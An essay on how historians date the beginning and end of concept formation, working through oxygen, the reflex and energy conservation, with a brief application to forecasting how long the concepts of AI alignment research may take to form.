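# Dating the start and end of concept formation in historical cases

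## What it means to date the formation of a concept

Concept formation is the process by which a vague or scattered idea becomes one that people can define, teach and use to state problems exactly. Historians and philosophers of science have studied it in many fields. *Conceptual Change*, a survey of that work by Gouvêa and Brigandt, mentions research on the electron, temperature, the gene, the virus and the synapse. Some of this research covers the first steps, when scientists know little about the phenomenon, and some covers how a concept changes long after it is established. The concepts of energy, entropy, the derivative, computability, correlation and the causal effect all formed through such a process. How many years each took depends on which events one counts as the beginning and the end, and historians often disagree about one or both.

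### Stating a problem and solving it

In the 1890s chemists were still looking for elements to fill the empty places in the periodic table. *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (Kuhn, 1962) describes this as ordinary scientific work. The search could be long and hard, but the chemists knew from the outset what an element was and what would count as finding one, so a success brought congratulations but no surprise.

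Infinity was a different sort of problem, because skill at arithmetic could not help until someone had defined what "plus" and "minus" mean when one of the numbers is infinite. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI, recalled in a 2018 strategy update that at age ten he wondered how 8 plus infinity could still be infinity. Subtracting infinity from both sides seems to give 8 = 0. He wrote that the best mathematicians of 1700 were just as confused.

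In the late nineteenth century Georg Cantor supplied the missing definition, under which two collections have the same size if their members can be paired off with none left over. If we put eight items in front of the list 1, 2, 3 and so on, the new items take places 1 to 8, the old 1 moves to place 9, and the old 2 moves to place 10. Every item still has a place, so eight plus this infinity is the same infinity. Subtracting this infinity from itself has no single answer, because removing every number above 8 leaves eight numbers, while removing the even numbers leaves infinitely many. A student can follow all of this in a few minutes, but arriving at the definition was slow.

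Sometimes nobody has even a confused version of the question. People had crossed plants and animals long before Gregor Mendel did, to get better crops or to settle arguments about paternity and the purity of bloodlines. The French philosopher Georges Canguilhem argues in *A Vital Rationalist*, a selection of his writings, that none of them was working on Mendel's problem. Mendel thought of heredity in terms of separate characters that combine with one another and appear in later generations at measurable frequencies. Until someone had the idea of such a character, nobody could ask how often one would appear. A more recent example is evolvability, the capacity of organisms and populations to evolve. According to Gouvêa and Brigandt, biologists took it for granted until around 1990, when they began to treat it as something that needs explaining.

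Solving problems and forming a concept can overlap. According to legend, probability began in 1654, when Blaise Pascal solved two problems and wrote to Pierre de Fermat. Ian Hacking notes in *Duality*, a chapter of *The Emergence of Probability*, that the problems were already old. Gamblers could state them in terms of stakes and throws without any general concept of probability, and solving them helped to produce that concept.

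The difference matters in practice to people who try to estimate how long AI alignment will take. Alignment here means making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers or users intend, though *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026) distinguishes three concepts that go by the name. Some researchers believe that the problem's central concepts, such as "agency" and "optimization", are still unformed. Soares wrote, "We are currently confused about how to precisely name the alignment problem," and looked to history for parallels, including Michael Faraday's intuitions about electromagnetism, which James Clerk Maxwell later turned into equations. John Wentworth's *The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025) still begins with sorting out confusions about agency and abstraction. If these researchers are right, the time that earlier fields needed to form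 their concepts may help estimate how much time alignment still needs. But Cole Wyeth (2026), in *We are confused about agency*, thinks existing theory probably contains most of the concepts needed to describe agency, and Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* reports that one researcher left the field because he expects current methods to be enough.

### Two ways to date the start and two to date the end

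Anyone who wants a duration needs a start and an end, and for each there is an early and a late candidate.

The *early start* is the first precursor that a historian has seriously proposed. A precursor is an earlier work that later readers see as containing the concept, or part of it, whether or not its author did. The proposal has to be serious because otherwise nearly every concept would begin in antiquity. In 1776, for example, Louis Dutens published a book that credited the ancients with a long list of modern discoveries, including the circulation of the blood, which he thought Hippocrates had known about. Canguilhem cites him as an extreme case.

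The *late start* is the first explicit statement of the question that the finished concept answered. Earlier hunches don't count, nor do cases where people used the idea without noticing it.

The *early end* is the first publication of a definition that is still taught as essentially correct, even if textbooks now use different notation or tidier wording. The date doesn't depend on how many people read the publication, so a definition that lay in an obscure journal for decades still counts from the day it came out.

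The *late end* is the point at which the field generally used the concept, or at which its scope last changed materially. The rule includes changes in scope because a concept can change after someone has defined it. A later change in what people take the concept to mean or cover is called a reinterpretation.

An invented example illustrates these rules. Suppose that in 1700 a physician publishes a treatise on fevers, one chapter of which, to a modern reader, contains an early form of a concept. Few people read it. In 1800 a learned society that has never heard of the physician publishes a question that nobody can yet answer because they lack the concept. In 1820 a professor publishes a definition that answers the question, and students still learn that definition today. Colleagues adopt it slowly, but by 1850 the whole field uses it. How long did the concept take to form?

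| | Early end (1820) | Late end (1850) |
|---|---|---|
| Late start (1800) | 20 years | 50 years |
| Early start (1700) | 120 years | 150 years |

Two historians could agree on all four dates, and on everything that happened in between, and still give durations of 20 and 150 years. The choice of start matters more than the choice of end in this case, because it changes the duration by 100 years rather than 30. In another case the end could easily matter more.

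Each of the four figures can be defended. The 20 years from question to definition are closest to the time people spent on the problem once they knew what it was. The 50-year figure is better for measuring when a field could rely on the idea, since a definition that hardly anyone uses does not help much. The durations from 1700 make sense if one thinks that the physician's chapter was real progress and that later work needed it or something like it. This is doubtful in the story as told, because the society had never heard of the physician. Real cases are usually less clear on this point.

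None of the rules gives the age of a word. The word "probability" is much older than 1660, as Hacking explains in the chapter *Opinion*, but its link with numerical ideas of randomness seems to have first appeared in print in 1662. A historian who relied on the word alone would date the start of the concept's formation far too early. The word can also give too late a date, when a concept is in use before it has a name.

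### What blurs the dates

The dates in the invented case are exact because they were invented too, but three difficulties blur the dates in real cases. Precursors blur the start, because a reader who already knows the finished concept can find traces of it in authors who were working on something else. Partial formulations blur both the start and the end, because several people may each publish a piece of the concept while none publishes the whole. Later reinterpretation blurs the end, because a definition that once looked complete can come to mean or cover something its author never considered.

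Each duration in the table could change considerably. If a historian found a similar chapter in a book from 1650, the durations of 120 and 150 years would become 170 and 200, and the other two would stay the same. If the professor's 1820 definition handled only some of the cases and a rival supplied the rest in 1835, the shortest duration would be either 20 or 35 years, depending on whether one considers the first version essentially correct. If the field extended the concept to a new class of phenomena in 1900, the late end would move to that year, and the duration of 50 years would become 100.

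The last of these has already come up in the debate about alignment. In the comments under Wyeth's post, readers argued over when biologists had stopped being confused about life. One commenter suggested that a naturalist working after Carl Linnaeus, who had given biology its system of classification, might well have felt that the confusion was over. The same commenter thought that a biologist in 1900 still lacked fundamental concepts, such as the networks through which genes regulate one another, and suspected that biologists in 2026 lack some too. On that view, an end date is always provisional, because a later insight can make the earlier state of knowledge look poor. The early end date is less exposed to this than the late one because it depends only on whether people still teach the definition, but that can change too as textbooks are revised.

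### From past durations to a forecast

Suppose a city wants to know how long its new tram line will take to build. It could study the line's soil, budget and contractor, or it could look at how long other tram lines took. Those other lines would be its reference class, a set of past cases used to estimate how a new case will go. If eight out of ten took more than six years, a planner might start by giving the new line an 80% chance of doing the same. A probability held before considering the detailed evidence about a case is called a prior. The planner may then raise or lower it after seeing the soil survey.

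Which cases belong in the reference class is a matter of judgement, and the choice can matter a lot. For example, *How hard a problem is alignment* (2026) compares alignment to past efforts such as the Apollo programme. The Apollo engineers could state their goal exactly, which was to land people on the Moon and bring them back. Someone who thinks that the terms of alignment are still unformed will object that this comparison makes alignment look better defined than it is, and will want a reference class of concepts that people had to form before they could state their problem.

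Forecasters often want to summarize a reference class with one number. The median is the middle value when the values are put in order, or, with an even number of cases, usually the point halfway between the two middle values. If five concepts took 10, 20, 30, 60 and 400 years to form, the median is 30 years. The average is 104 years, longer than four of the five took, because the one very slow case raises it. Historical durations tend to include a few very long ones like this, which is a good reason to prefer the median.

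Forecasters must choose their dating rules before making any of these calculations. Two forecasters who use the same reference class and summarise it the same way can still get very different estimates if they date concepts differently. If every concept in the class had a history like the invented one, the median would be 20 years for a forecaster who paired the late start with the early end, and 150 for one who paired the early start with the late end. The start date for the new problem should come from the same rule. Someone who counts past concepts from their first precursor, but alignment from its first explicit statement, will count too few years of work already done on alignment, and so will expect it to take longer than the comparison warrants.

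### Whether such dates mean anything

The four rules are conventions for measuring different cases in the same way. A person can use the early start for a concept without believing that the concept existed at that date. They can also use the rules without settling what a concept is. Gouvêa and Brigandt point out that scholars can study how particular concepts behave without taking a position on that question.

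Historians and philosophers disagree about whether dates for the formation of a concept mean anything. Hacking gave one, calling the decade around 1660 "the birth time of probability". Kuhn thought that any exact date for the discovery of a new sort of phenomenon must be arbitrary. Canguilhem regarded the precursor as a counterfeit object that historians had created. Quentin Skinner (1969), in *Meaning and understanding in the history of ideas*, denied that thinkers of different ages share perennial problems.

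Canguilhem's objection applies to the early start, so a reader who accepts it can drop the bottom row of the table and keep the 20 and the 50 years. Skinner's casts doubt on any duration long enough for the question itself to have changed, but it has much less force against twenty years of work on a published question. Kuhn's leaves the most room for dating. He accepted that one can often name a time before which nobody had made the discovery and a later time by which somebody had, and objected only to picking a moment in between. A range of durations, with the rule behind each one stated, fits that view better than a single figure.

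## Oxygen and the reflex, two disputes over what counts as having a concept

Oxygen was Kuhn's main example of a discovery without an exact date. Three chemists made the gas within a few years of one another, and each had a different idea of what it was. Physiologists and historians have argued similarly about the reflex since 1858, when one of them credited the concept to René Descartes. Both disputes are about how much of a concept someone has to get right before we can say that he had it, since who wrote what, and when, is mostly settled. The answer can change the estimate of how long a concept took to form by decades.

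### Three chemists and one gas

In the 1770s most chemists explained burning by phlogiston, a substance they believed burning bodies release into the air. According to this theory, a candle under a glass jar goes out because the air in the jar cannot take up any more phlogiston.

The Swedish apothecary Carl Wilhelm Scheele was the first to make a fairly pure sample of oxygen, around 1771 or 1772. He called it "fire air" and believed that heat was a compound of this air and phlogiston. His book on it came out only in 1777, after others had announced the gas several times.

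Joseph Priestley, an English minister and chemist, collected the gas in 1774 by heating red oxide of mercury, as part of a study of the gases that many solids give off. He took it for nitrous oxide, which he already knew. After further tests in 1775, he concluded that it was common air with less phlogiston than usual, or "dephlogisticated air". On this view, things burned so well in it because it had more room for the phlogiston they released.

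A standard test for the quality of air made oxygen harder to recognize. Chemists mixed two volumes of the air with one volume of nitric oxide, shook the mixture over water and measured how much gas was left. These proportions suited common air but included too little nitric oxide to use up pure oxygen, so oxygen gave a result close to that of common air. Priestley only later, and partly by accident, tried four times as much nitric oxide, which left almost no gas.

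In 1772 Antoine Lavoisier deposited a sealed note with the secretary of the French Academy of Sciences, recording his belief that burning bodies absorb part of the atmosphere. After Priestley's experiments of 1774, and possibly after a hint from Priestley, he heated the same oxide of mercury. In April 1775 he told the Academy that the gas it gave off was ordinary air, only purer. *Scientific Discoveries and the End of Natural Philosophy* (Schaffer, 1986) quotes a notebook entry of February 1776 in which Lavoisier still identified the gas as Priestley's dephlogisticated air. By 1777 Lavoisier had decided that it was a distinct substance and one of the two main constituents of the atmosphere, but Priestley never accepted this.

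### Why Kuhn gives an interval

In *Anomaly and the Emergence of Scientific Discoveries*, a chapter of his 1962 book, Kuhn argues that discovering a new sort of thing means recognizing both that it exists and what it is. Priestley produced oxygen in 1774 but misidentified it, as did Lavoisier in 1775. Kuhn therefore treats the discovery as lasting from 1774 to 1777 or shortly afterwards.

He also objects that Priestley's sample was impure. If holding impure oxygen counted as discovering it, everyone who ever bottled ordinary air would have discovered it. Schindler (2015), in *Scientific Discovery*, finds this objection irrelevant, and he seems to be right, because a perfectly pure sample would not have helped Priestley understand what was in the bottle.

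Even 1777 is open to challenge. Lavoisier thought until his death that oxygen was a "principle of acidity", and that oxygen gas formed when this principle combined with caloric, the supposed matter of heat. Both ideas were wrong, since hydrochloric acid contains no oxygen and heat is not a substance. According to Kuhn, chemists kept the principle of acidity until after 1810 and caloric until the 1860s. If we require a conception without serious errors, the time it took to form the concept grows from three years (1774 to 1777) to more than thirty-five if we count to the end of the principle of acidity, and to more than eighty-five if we count to the end of caloric.

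Kuhn mentions this possibility mainly to show where it leads, since oxygen had become a standard chemical substance before either caloric or the acidity principle disappeared. But it exposes a weak point in the early end rule, which leaves unclear how wrong a definition can be and still count as "essentially correct". Caloric seems harmless, because removing it from Lavoisier's account doesn't change which gas is oxygen or what that gas does when a candle burns. The acidity principle is more of a problem, because a chemist who believed it would expect to find oxygen in hydrochloric acid, which contains none.

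### Hudson's date

Hudson (2001), in *Discoveries, When and By Whom?*, thinks that Kuhn fails to date the discovery because he never says how well a discoverer must understand the thing discovered. Hudson himself requires only a "base description", good enough to pick the thing out in normal circumstances. The discoverer must also show by experiment or observation that something fits this description. What fits it must really be the thing in question, and that thing must be new to the discoverer's community.

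A base description can pick out an object even if it is partly false. At a party, "the man with the martini" may pick out Tom even if his martini glass contains ginger ale. Hudson argues that Priestley could similarly pick out oxygen while believing that it was air without phlogiston.

Hudson credits Priestley with describing a gas that is highly respirable, supports burning and is a constituent of common air. Priestley showed that it was not carbon dioxide, which puts out flames and kills animals, and repeated the nitric oxide test until the gas gave results that common air does not. He therefore meets the standard, but Lavoisier's description of early 1775 does not, because "good common air" refers to the wrong gas.

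The last clause of Hudson's description does not fit Priestley very well. Priestley never agreed that the gas was one of the two main constituents of the atmosphere, so the clause sounds more like Lavoisier in 1777. Hudson could probably drop it, because "better than common air for both flames and breathing" was enough to single out oxygen in 1775. Nitrous oxide also keeps a flame alight, but an animal cannot live in it.

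Hudson's standard may not settle who came first. He concludes that Scheele met it before Priestley, but allows that more historical work might change this. If Scheele was first, the discovery would date to the early 1770s, years before most chemists could have heard of it. The early end rule avoids this difficulty by counting only publications, which dates Scheele's discovery to 1777 and leaves Priestley ahead of him.

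Schindler's *Kuhn on Scientific Discovery* raises a stronger objection by applying Hudson's standard to the electron. Cathode rays, which we now know to be streams of electrons, make the wall of a glass tube glow green. The description "whatever makes the glass glow" picks them out, and Julius Plücker could have pointed to the glow in 1858. Historians usually credit the discovery to J. J. Thomson, who argued in 1897 that the rays consisted of negatively charged particles much smaller than atoms. Hudson's standard would move the discovery back almost forty years, to a time when nobody had any such particle in mind. 1858 cannot be a date for the concept of an electron, even if one accepts it as the date of the discovery.

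Schindler proposes a standard between Hudson's and Kuhn's. The discoverer must correctly identify enough of the thing's essential properties to distinguish it from everything else known at the time. Negative charge was enough for Thomson in 1897, though it would not be today, because nobody then knew of another negatively charged subatomic particle. By this standard, Priestley found that oxygen exists, and Lavoisier found what it is, a chemical substance with its own mass. Lavoisier's mistakes about heat and acids do not count against him. This reading of "essentially correct" is workable and puts the early end for oxygen at 1777.

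### Finding first or conceiving first

People found oxygen before they had the right idea of it. Kuhn distinguished discoveries of this kind from those in which the idea comes first. He dropped the distinction from his book, but Schindler has revived it with newer examples.

In 1958 Ronald Mason and Arthur Raff detected long bands of unusually strong and unusually weak magnetism on the floor of the eastern Pacific. They could not explain the pattern, and their models dealt only with the strong bands. In 1963 Vine, Matthews and Morley explained both kinds of band. Molten rock comes up along the ocean ridges, spreads outwards and records the Earth's magnetic field, which reverses from time to time. In the case of the Higgs boson, the theory came first. Peter Higgs and several others predicted the particle in 1964, and physicists at the CERN laboratory near Geneva confirmed it in 2012 and 2013.

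The difference affects which durations belong in a reference class for concept formation. For five years after 1958, geologists knew about the bands but lacked the concept they needed. Physicists had the concept of the Higgs boson from 1964, but for almost fifty years they lacked, among other things, a machine powerful enough to produce one. That delay belongs in a reference class for large experiments, and it would be a mistake to include it in one for concept formation.

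### The story Lavoisier told in 1783

Schaffer is more sceptical than Kuhn. He argues that a research community labels an event a "discovery" afterwards, and that in doing so it also endorses the methods of the person it honours. One of his examples is Uranus, which Lemonnier recorded six times in January 1769 and took for a star. William Herschel, who is credited with discovering it, saw it in March 1781 and took it for a comet until the following spring, by which time several other astronomers had described it as a planet.

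For oxygen, Schaffer compares Lavoisier's notebooks with what Lavoisier later published. In February 1775 Lavoisier wrote that his results agreed very well with Priestley's system, but added that there was a notable difference, which he could not identify. In 1783, during a dispute with the defenders of phlogiston, he published an account that dated his discovery to the spring of 1775. He claimed to have discovered the cause of the weight that metals gain when they turn into oxides, not a new gas. Priestley complained that the French chemists misreported his results by leaving out his nitric oxide test, and that their experiments needed apparatus so expensive that few people could repeat them.

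This is good evidence against taking a date from a discoverer's memoirs. It is weaker evidence against dates in general, because Schaffer uses reliably dated notebook entries to expose the story of 1783. His remaining objection is that we pick out 1777 only because we know that later chemists sided with Lavoisier. That is true, and the early end rule relies on the same hindsight. Historians who want to understand Priestley should avoid such hindsight, but it is hard to work out how long it took to reach a lasting idea without it.

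### Descartes, Willis and the reflex

When something touches the eye, the eyelid closes involuntarily. In a reflex like this, one signal travels along a nerve to the brain or spinal cord, and another comes back to the muscle. In 1858 the Berlin physiologist Emil du Bois-Reymond announced that Descartes had described such movements correctly two centuries earlier and had compared them to reflection. Canguilhem, who published a book on the history of the reflex in 1955, credited Thomas Willis instead, an English physician of the generation after Descartes.

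Canguilhem's criterion, as Schmidgen explains in *Concepts have a life of their own*, was that a concept has three components: a phenomenon, a word for it, and a definition that ties the word to the phenomenon. Descartes's *The Passions of the Soul* (1649) contains the first two, but in different places. Article 13 describes the eye shutting when something suddenly approaches it, which is certainly a reflex. Article 36 contains the words *esprits réfléchis*, "reflected spirits", but deals with much more complicated behaviour. Descartes used the expression only once and never connected it with the blink.

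Canguilhem also argues that Descartes could not easily have made the connection. Descartes pictured a nerve as a tube containing fine threads. A stimulus pulled on a thread and opened pores in the brain. "Animal spirits", a very fine fluid, then ran down the tube and inflated the muscle. Canguilhem compares the inward half of this process to pulling a bell cord and the outward half to blowing air into an organ pipe. Light that strikes a mirror is still light when it comes back, but in Descartes's nerve a tug travels in and a fluid flows out, so nothing is reflected.

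Willis thought that the spirits could travel along a nerve in both directions, so a movement could run inwards to the brain and turn back. He compared the spirits to light, and believed that they set off a small explosion when they reached the muscle, like gunpowder in a cannon. In a 1670 work on muscular motion, he described a reflected motion as one that follows at once from a sensation, and gave the example of rubbing the skin when something tickles it. The phenomenon, the word and the definition appear together in this work. His physiology was no more accurate than Descartes's, since muscles do not contract by exploding, but later physiologists kept the idea of a movement that goes in and comes back.

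Later authors changed much of Willis's account of the reflex. Willis had put the turning point in the brain. In the eighteenth century, physicians noticed that a frog without a head still jumps if someone pinches its toe, and by 1784 Georg Prochaska, a professor in Prague and Vienna, had moved the turning point to the spinal cord and the lowest part of the brain. Prochaska also observed that people are sometimes conscious of their reflexes. Canguilhem says the definition was in place by 1800, but he assembles it from the work of Willis and five later authors, none of whom had published all of it, and he admits that as a whole it is an ideal.

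In 1833 Marshall Hall in Britain and Johannes Müller in Germany both described the spinal cord as the link between a sensory nerve and a motor nerve. They could do so because Charles Bell and François Magendie had shown, between 1811 and 1822, that sensation and movement depend on different nerve fibres. By 1850 physiologists had laboratory instruments for producing and studying reflexes. From 1898 Charles Sherrington showed that even a simple reflex depends on the state of the whole organism and is therefore more than a fixed connection between one stimulus and one muscle.

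### The attack on precursors and the charge of bias

Canguilhem thinks that crediting Descartes with the concept of the reflex is one case of a general mistake about precursors. He argues that calling someone a precursor makes sense only if the later person followed the same path. Historians would have to show that both people were asking the same question, for the same reasons, with the same guiding concepts. Aristarchus of Samos put the Sun at the centre of the universe in antiquity, but Canguilhem refuses to call him a precursor of Copernicus, who wanted a coherent system of the heavens and criticized earlier astronomers for not having one.

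Taken literally, this standard is extremely strict. Few people who lived a century apart would meet it, and anyone who did would already have had the concept. Even Willis would fail if we compared him directly with Müller. Canguilhem's better defence is that he follows a series of corrections. The idea of reflection reappears in the work of the French physician Jean Astruc in 1736, and one author after another then alters it. Du Bois-Reymond added Descartes to this history only in 1858. He wanted to rebuke a professor at Olmütz who had just claimed the reflex for Prochaska out of Czech national pride, and to find a famous precursor for his own view that living things are mechanisms.

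Joseph Schiller turned the same kind of accusation against Canguilhem in 1978. According to Wolfe's *The Return of Vitalism*, Schiller charged him and other French historians with playing down Descartes for the sake of vitalism, the view that mechanical explanations of living things always leave something out. Canguilhem had made the charge easy to bring by describing his own book as a defence of vitalist biology.

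Canguilhem's sympathies are a reason to check his claims, and many of them can be checked, for instance by reading articles 13 and 36. Geneviève Rodis-Lewis found passages in Descartes that Canguilhem does not mention, including one about a dog that is whipped while a violin plays and learns to run away from the sound. That passage adds another phenomenon but not a definition, so it does not overturn the verdict. Stephen Gaukroger objects that Canguilhem makes Descartes too crude a mechanist, because Descartes could explain bodies the way one explains machines and still say what their parts were for. Gaukroger may well be right, but his objection does not supply the missing definition.

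The criterion itself is harder to defend against Schiller. Canguilhem requires the inward and outward movements to be of the same kind because he takes the image of reflection to be central to the concept. Someone who thought the important step was to explain automatic movement without the soul would choose a different test, and Descartes would do much better on it. We can't settle which test to use by reading Descartes or Willis.

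### What this does to the four rules

For these two cases the following dates are defensible.

| | Oxygen | Reflex |
|---|---|---|
| Early start | 1727, Hales | 1649, Descartes |
| Late start | 1772, Lavoisier's sealed note | 1736, Astruc |
| Early end | 1777, Lavoisier | 1833, Hall and Müller |
| Late end | by 1810, general use | 1898, Sherrington |

Schaffer lists Stephen Hales, an English clergyman who collected gases from heated solids, among the possible discoverers of oxygen. The late start dates are the least certain. In his note, Lavoisier implied the question of what burning takes from the air but did not quite ask it. Astruc asked how a stimulus in one part of the body can produce a reaction in another, which is close to the question the finished concept answered. With these dates, the concept of oxygen took between 5 and about 80 years to form, and that of the reflex between 97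 and 249.

Kuhn would replace the single year 1777 with his interval, so a duration that ends with oxygen should have an uncertainty of about three years, which is small compared with the other disagreements. Hudson would insist on a single, earlier date, either 1775 if the discovery has to be public or the early 1770s if Scheele's unpublished work counts. He would not count the time the rest of the field took to catch up, so the later dates no longer apply.

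Canguilhem would reject most early starting dates. He would exclude Hales because Hales was measuring how much air solids contain, not asking what burning takes from the atmosphere. He would also exclude Descartes and date the start of the reflex concept to Willis in 1670. Excluding Hales cuts the time to Lavoisier's definition from 50 years to 5, while excluding Descartes cuts the time to Hall and Müller only from 184 years to 163.

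## Energy, a law stated in parts by several people

If a falling weight turns a paddle in a tank of water, the water gets slightly warmer. The weight loses energy, the water gains it, and the total stays the same. The law of conservation of energy extends this to every process, including those that involve electricity, light or chemical reactions. Several people published parts of the law in the 1840s, in different words and for different reasons, but none of their papers contains everything physics students now learn as conservation of energy. With oxygen and the reflex, the dispute was about how much one person had to get right. For energy we also have to ask how many of the parts are required, and whether one person must have them all.

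### Kuhn's twelve pioneers

Kuhn, who refused to give the discovery of oxygen an exact date, had already written about energy in 1959, in *Energy Conservation as an Example of Simultaneous Discovery*. He listed twelve men who he believed had each independently reached a significant part of the law, nearly all between 1830 and 1850. Kipnis (2014), in *Thermodynamics and Mechanical Equivalent of Heat*, quotes the passage in which Kuhn explains what they achieved.

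Julius Robert Mayer, James Joule, Ludvig Colding and Hermann von Helmholtz announced a general law between 1842 and 1847, and applied it to concrete quantities. Sadi Carnot, Marc Séguin, Karl Holtzmann and Gustave-Adolphe Hirn dealt only with heat and mechanical work. They were convinced that one can turn into the other at a fixed rate, which they calculated. Friedrich Mohr, William Grove, Michael Faraday and Justus von Liebig wrote of a single "force" in nature that takes many forms and that nothing can create or destroy. Their statements were as general as the law, but not quantitative.

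*Employment Before Formulation* (Katzir, 2019) notes that Kuhn called these men "pioneers" rather than discoverers because their ideas differed so much. *Conservation and controversy* (Kragh, 2009) points out that only hindsight lets us see that Mayer and Joule discovered the same thing. Someone comparing the four general announcements in 1847 could easily have missed the connection, because Mayer wrote about causes and effects, Joule about machines and heat, Colding about the imperishable forces of a created world, and Helmholtz about particles that attract and repel one another.

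### What each of the four had

The most important number in these papers is the mechanical equivalent of heat, the amount of work that produces a given amount of heat. Its modern value is about 4.19 joules per calorie.

| | Equivalent, in joules per calorie | How general the law was | Mathematical form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mayer, 1842 | 3.6 | All forces of inanimate nature | No general equation |
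| Joule, 1843 | 4.5, then 4.2 by 1847 | Asserted for all of nature, measured for heat and work | A fixed rate of exchange |
| Colding, 1843 | None until 1847, then 3.7 | All forces, and later thought as well | Heat proportional to work |
| Helmholtz, 1847 | None of his own | All of physics, if it reduces to mechanics | A general equation |

Mayer was a ship's doctor in the Dutch East Indies when he noticed that his patients' venous blood was unusually red. He concluded that the body uses less oxygen to keep warm in a hot climate (*John Tyndall rescues Julius Mayer, 1862*, 2023). This led him to wonder how a cause passes into its effects. His 1842 paper starts from the principle that "forces are causes", so a force can change form but cannot vanish.

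Mayer did no experiments of his own for that paper. According to Fowler's *The Discovery of Energy Conservation*, he got his number from French measurements on gases. A gas needs more heat to reach a given temperature if it can expand while it warms, because it then has to push back the surrounding air. If the extra heat turns into the work of pushing, comparing the two gives the rate of exchange between heat and work. Mayer calculated that warming water by one degree Celsius takes as much work as lifting the same weight of water 365 metres, a figure that Linda Hall Library's *Julius Robert von Mayer* (2023) also gives.

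Joule, a brewer's son from Manchester, built electric motors. According to *The Conservation of Energy* (Bowler and Morus, 2020), he wanted to know how much work a motor could do for each pound of zinc its battery used, and this question led him to the relation between work and heat. In 1843 he reported that the work needed to lift 838 pounds one foot would warm a pound of water by one degree Fahrenheit. Merz (1906) lists his later values as 770, 890 and, in 1847, 781.5. The modern figure is about 778. His confidence that nothing in nature is ever lost went well beyond these measurements and rested partly on his belief in an orderly creation.

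Colding, a Danish engineer, also had a religious starting point. His teacher Hans Christian Ørsted received the idea coolly in 1840 and sent him to do experiments. In 1843 Colding reported that the heat from friction is strictly proportional to the work done against it, but he did not work out the ratio until 1847. Kragh adds that the 1843 paper was not printed until 1856, and then only in Danish.

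It is also doubtful that the quantity Colding thought constant was energy. He believed that thinking consumes the forces of nature and that the constant total includes mental activity. In an 1856 address, he concluded that the physical forces must be shrinking as intellectual life develops. Physicists today would not accept this. Katzir reports that the historian Kenneth Caneva denies that Colding had either the concept of energy or the law of its conservation.

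Helmholtz was an army surgeon in Potsdam when he presented *Über die Erhaltung der Kraft* to the Physical Society in Berlin on 23 July 1847. He started from a physical assumption and worked out what followed. The assumption could be either that work cannot be obtained from nothing or that matter consists of particles whose forces act along the line between them and depend only on their distance. Katzir explains that Helmholtz derived conservation from each.

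In modern notation, the result for a single body is

½*mv*² + *U* = constant,

where *m* is the body's mass, *v* its speed and *U* the work stored in its position. Suppose that someone holds a two-kilogram stone five metres above the ground. About 100 joules are stored in its position and none in its motion. Halfway down there are 50 of each, and just before the stone lands all 100 are in its motion. Then the stone hits the ground and lies still, and both terms are zero. Before the 1840s a student of mechanics could say that the law did not apply to such collisions. Helmholtz could say that the 100 joules had gone into the motions and positions of particles too small to see, mostly as heat.

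His equation was the most complete of the four statements, but it applied to all of physics only if everything in physics could be reduced to forces of this kind. Physicists still accept the law, though they no longer make that assumption.

### Whether Helmholtz's "Kraft" was energy

Around 1847 German writers used *Kraft*, the ordinary German word for force, to mean energy as well. The two are different quantities. A book on a table presses down with the same force on the ground floor as in the attic, but it has more energy in the attic. Force also has a direction, unlike energy.

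The historian Yehuda Elkana argued in the 1970s that Helmholtz had not fully separated force from energy. *Die Erhaltung der Kraft* (2011), a short account of Helmholtz's 1847 paper, quotes Elkana and agrees that "energy" is a good translation of *Kraft* in some of the paper's sentences and impossible in others. According to Elkana, Helmholtz was already convinced that some basic entity in nature stays constant, and then had to identify it. Elkana calls the period after 1847 the "fixing stage", when *Kraft* came to mean energy wherever conservation was the subject and *Energie* slowly replaced it. On this view, the law came first and the concept was settled afterwards. Linda Hall Library gives the more familiar order, in which the pioneers discovered energy and then found that its total does not change.

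People can state a law about something they have not yet defined, as the stone on the ground shows. Someone who is sure that nothing has been lost will look for the missing 100 joules, and will count heat as a form of the same quantity once the amounts agree. The law therefore helps to determine what the concept covers. Mueller (2020) also holds that the law, not the concept, set off the revolution in nineteenth-century physics.

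Elkana seems right about the word but only partly right about the quantity. Helmholtz was one of the first to notice that *Kraft* was ambiguous, and he knew from mechanics that Newtonian forces do not in general stay constant. He defined *Kraft* as the capacity of matter to produce effects, and he measured effects by mechanical work. Together, these come very close to James Clerk Maxwell's 1871 definition of energy as the capacity for doing work, which Kipnis says textbooks usually follow. But Helmholtz had no way to apply the definition to heat or electricity without first making assumptions about hidden particles.

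*Energy in Contemporary Textbooks* finds that some textbooks define energy as the capacity for doing work, others define it as something that can change form but cannot be created or destroyed, and a few say that we do not know what it is. If the early end rule required wording that every teacher accepts, energy would not have an early end yet. It seems more reasonable to apply the rule to the quantity that students learn to calculate, which is in Helmholtz's equation.

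Caneva disputes Elkana's order of events. In *The Emergence of Conservation of Energy in the Nineteenth Century*, he studies twenty scientists and concludes that only Mohr and Mayer had both the concept of energy and the principle of its conservation. If so, Mayer had the concept five years before Helmholtz's paper, and the "fixing stage" did not create it. But Caneva also argues that the concept became clear through exchanges among many scientists, so much of the fixing could still have happened after 1842.

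### Other replies to Kuhn

Kuhn explained the cluster of discoveries by three things: the growing number of known ways to turn one force into another, the interest in engines, and *Naturphilosophie*, a German movement that treated nature as a single connected whole. Only the interest in engines has held up as an explanation, and it mattered to Joule but not to Helmholtz. Katzir reports that P. M. Heimann found that physicists already knew of many conversions between forces in the late eighteenth century, and that closer study has not connected any important contributor with *Naturphilosophie*.

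Whether the pioneers worked independently matters more for dating. Kuhn believed that Mayer, Joule and Colding each worked in complete ignorance of the others. *Kuhn Revisited*, a conference paper of July 2026, argues that nearly everyone involved either had contact with some of the others or knew their relevant work, and that Mayer's papers were much better known than historians have thought. Kipnis's survey of the scientific literature supports the second point. Of 25 articles from 1845 to 1850 that he examined, 14 mention Joule, 8 mention Mayer and only one mentions Helmholtz. These articles appeared too late to show that Joule had read Mayer in 1843, but they make it hard to treat Mayer's paper as a private insight that played no part in what followed.

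Elkana denied that the discovery was simultaneous, because the people involved were working on different problems. The British wanted to know how efficiently one mechanical power could be converted into another, while the Germans were concerned with animal heat and philosophical questions about conservation. Crosbie Smith went further and argued that there was no preexisting truth about nature to discover. As Katzir summarizes him, energy was a new way of organizing physics that William Thomson and other scientists in northern Britain promoted, and its spread was more important than its first formulation. Bowler and Morus also ask whether a theoretical generalization can be discovered. If Smith is right, any date in the 1840s deserves less weight than the 1850s, when Thomson and his colleagues were building the new physics.

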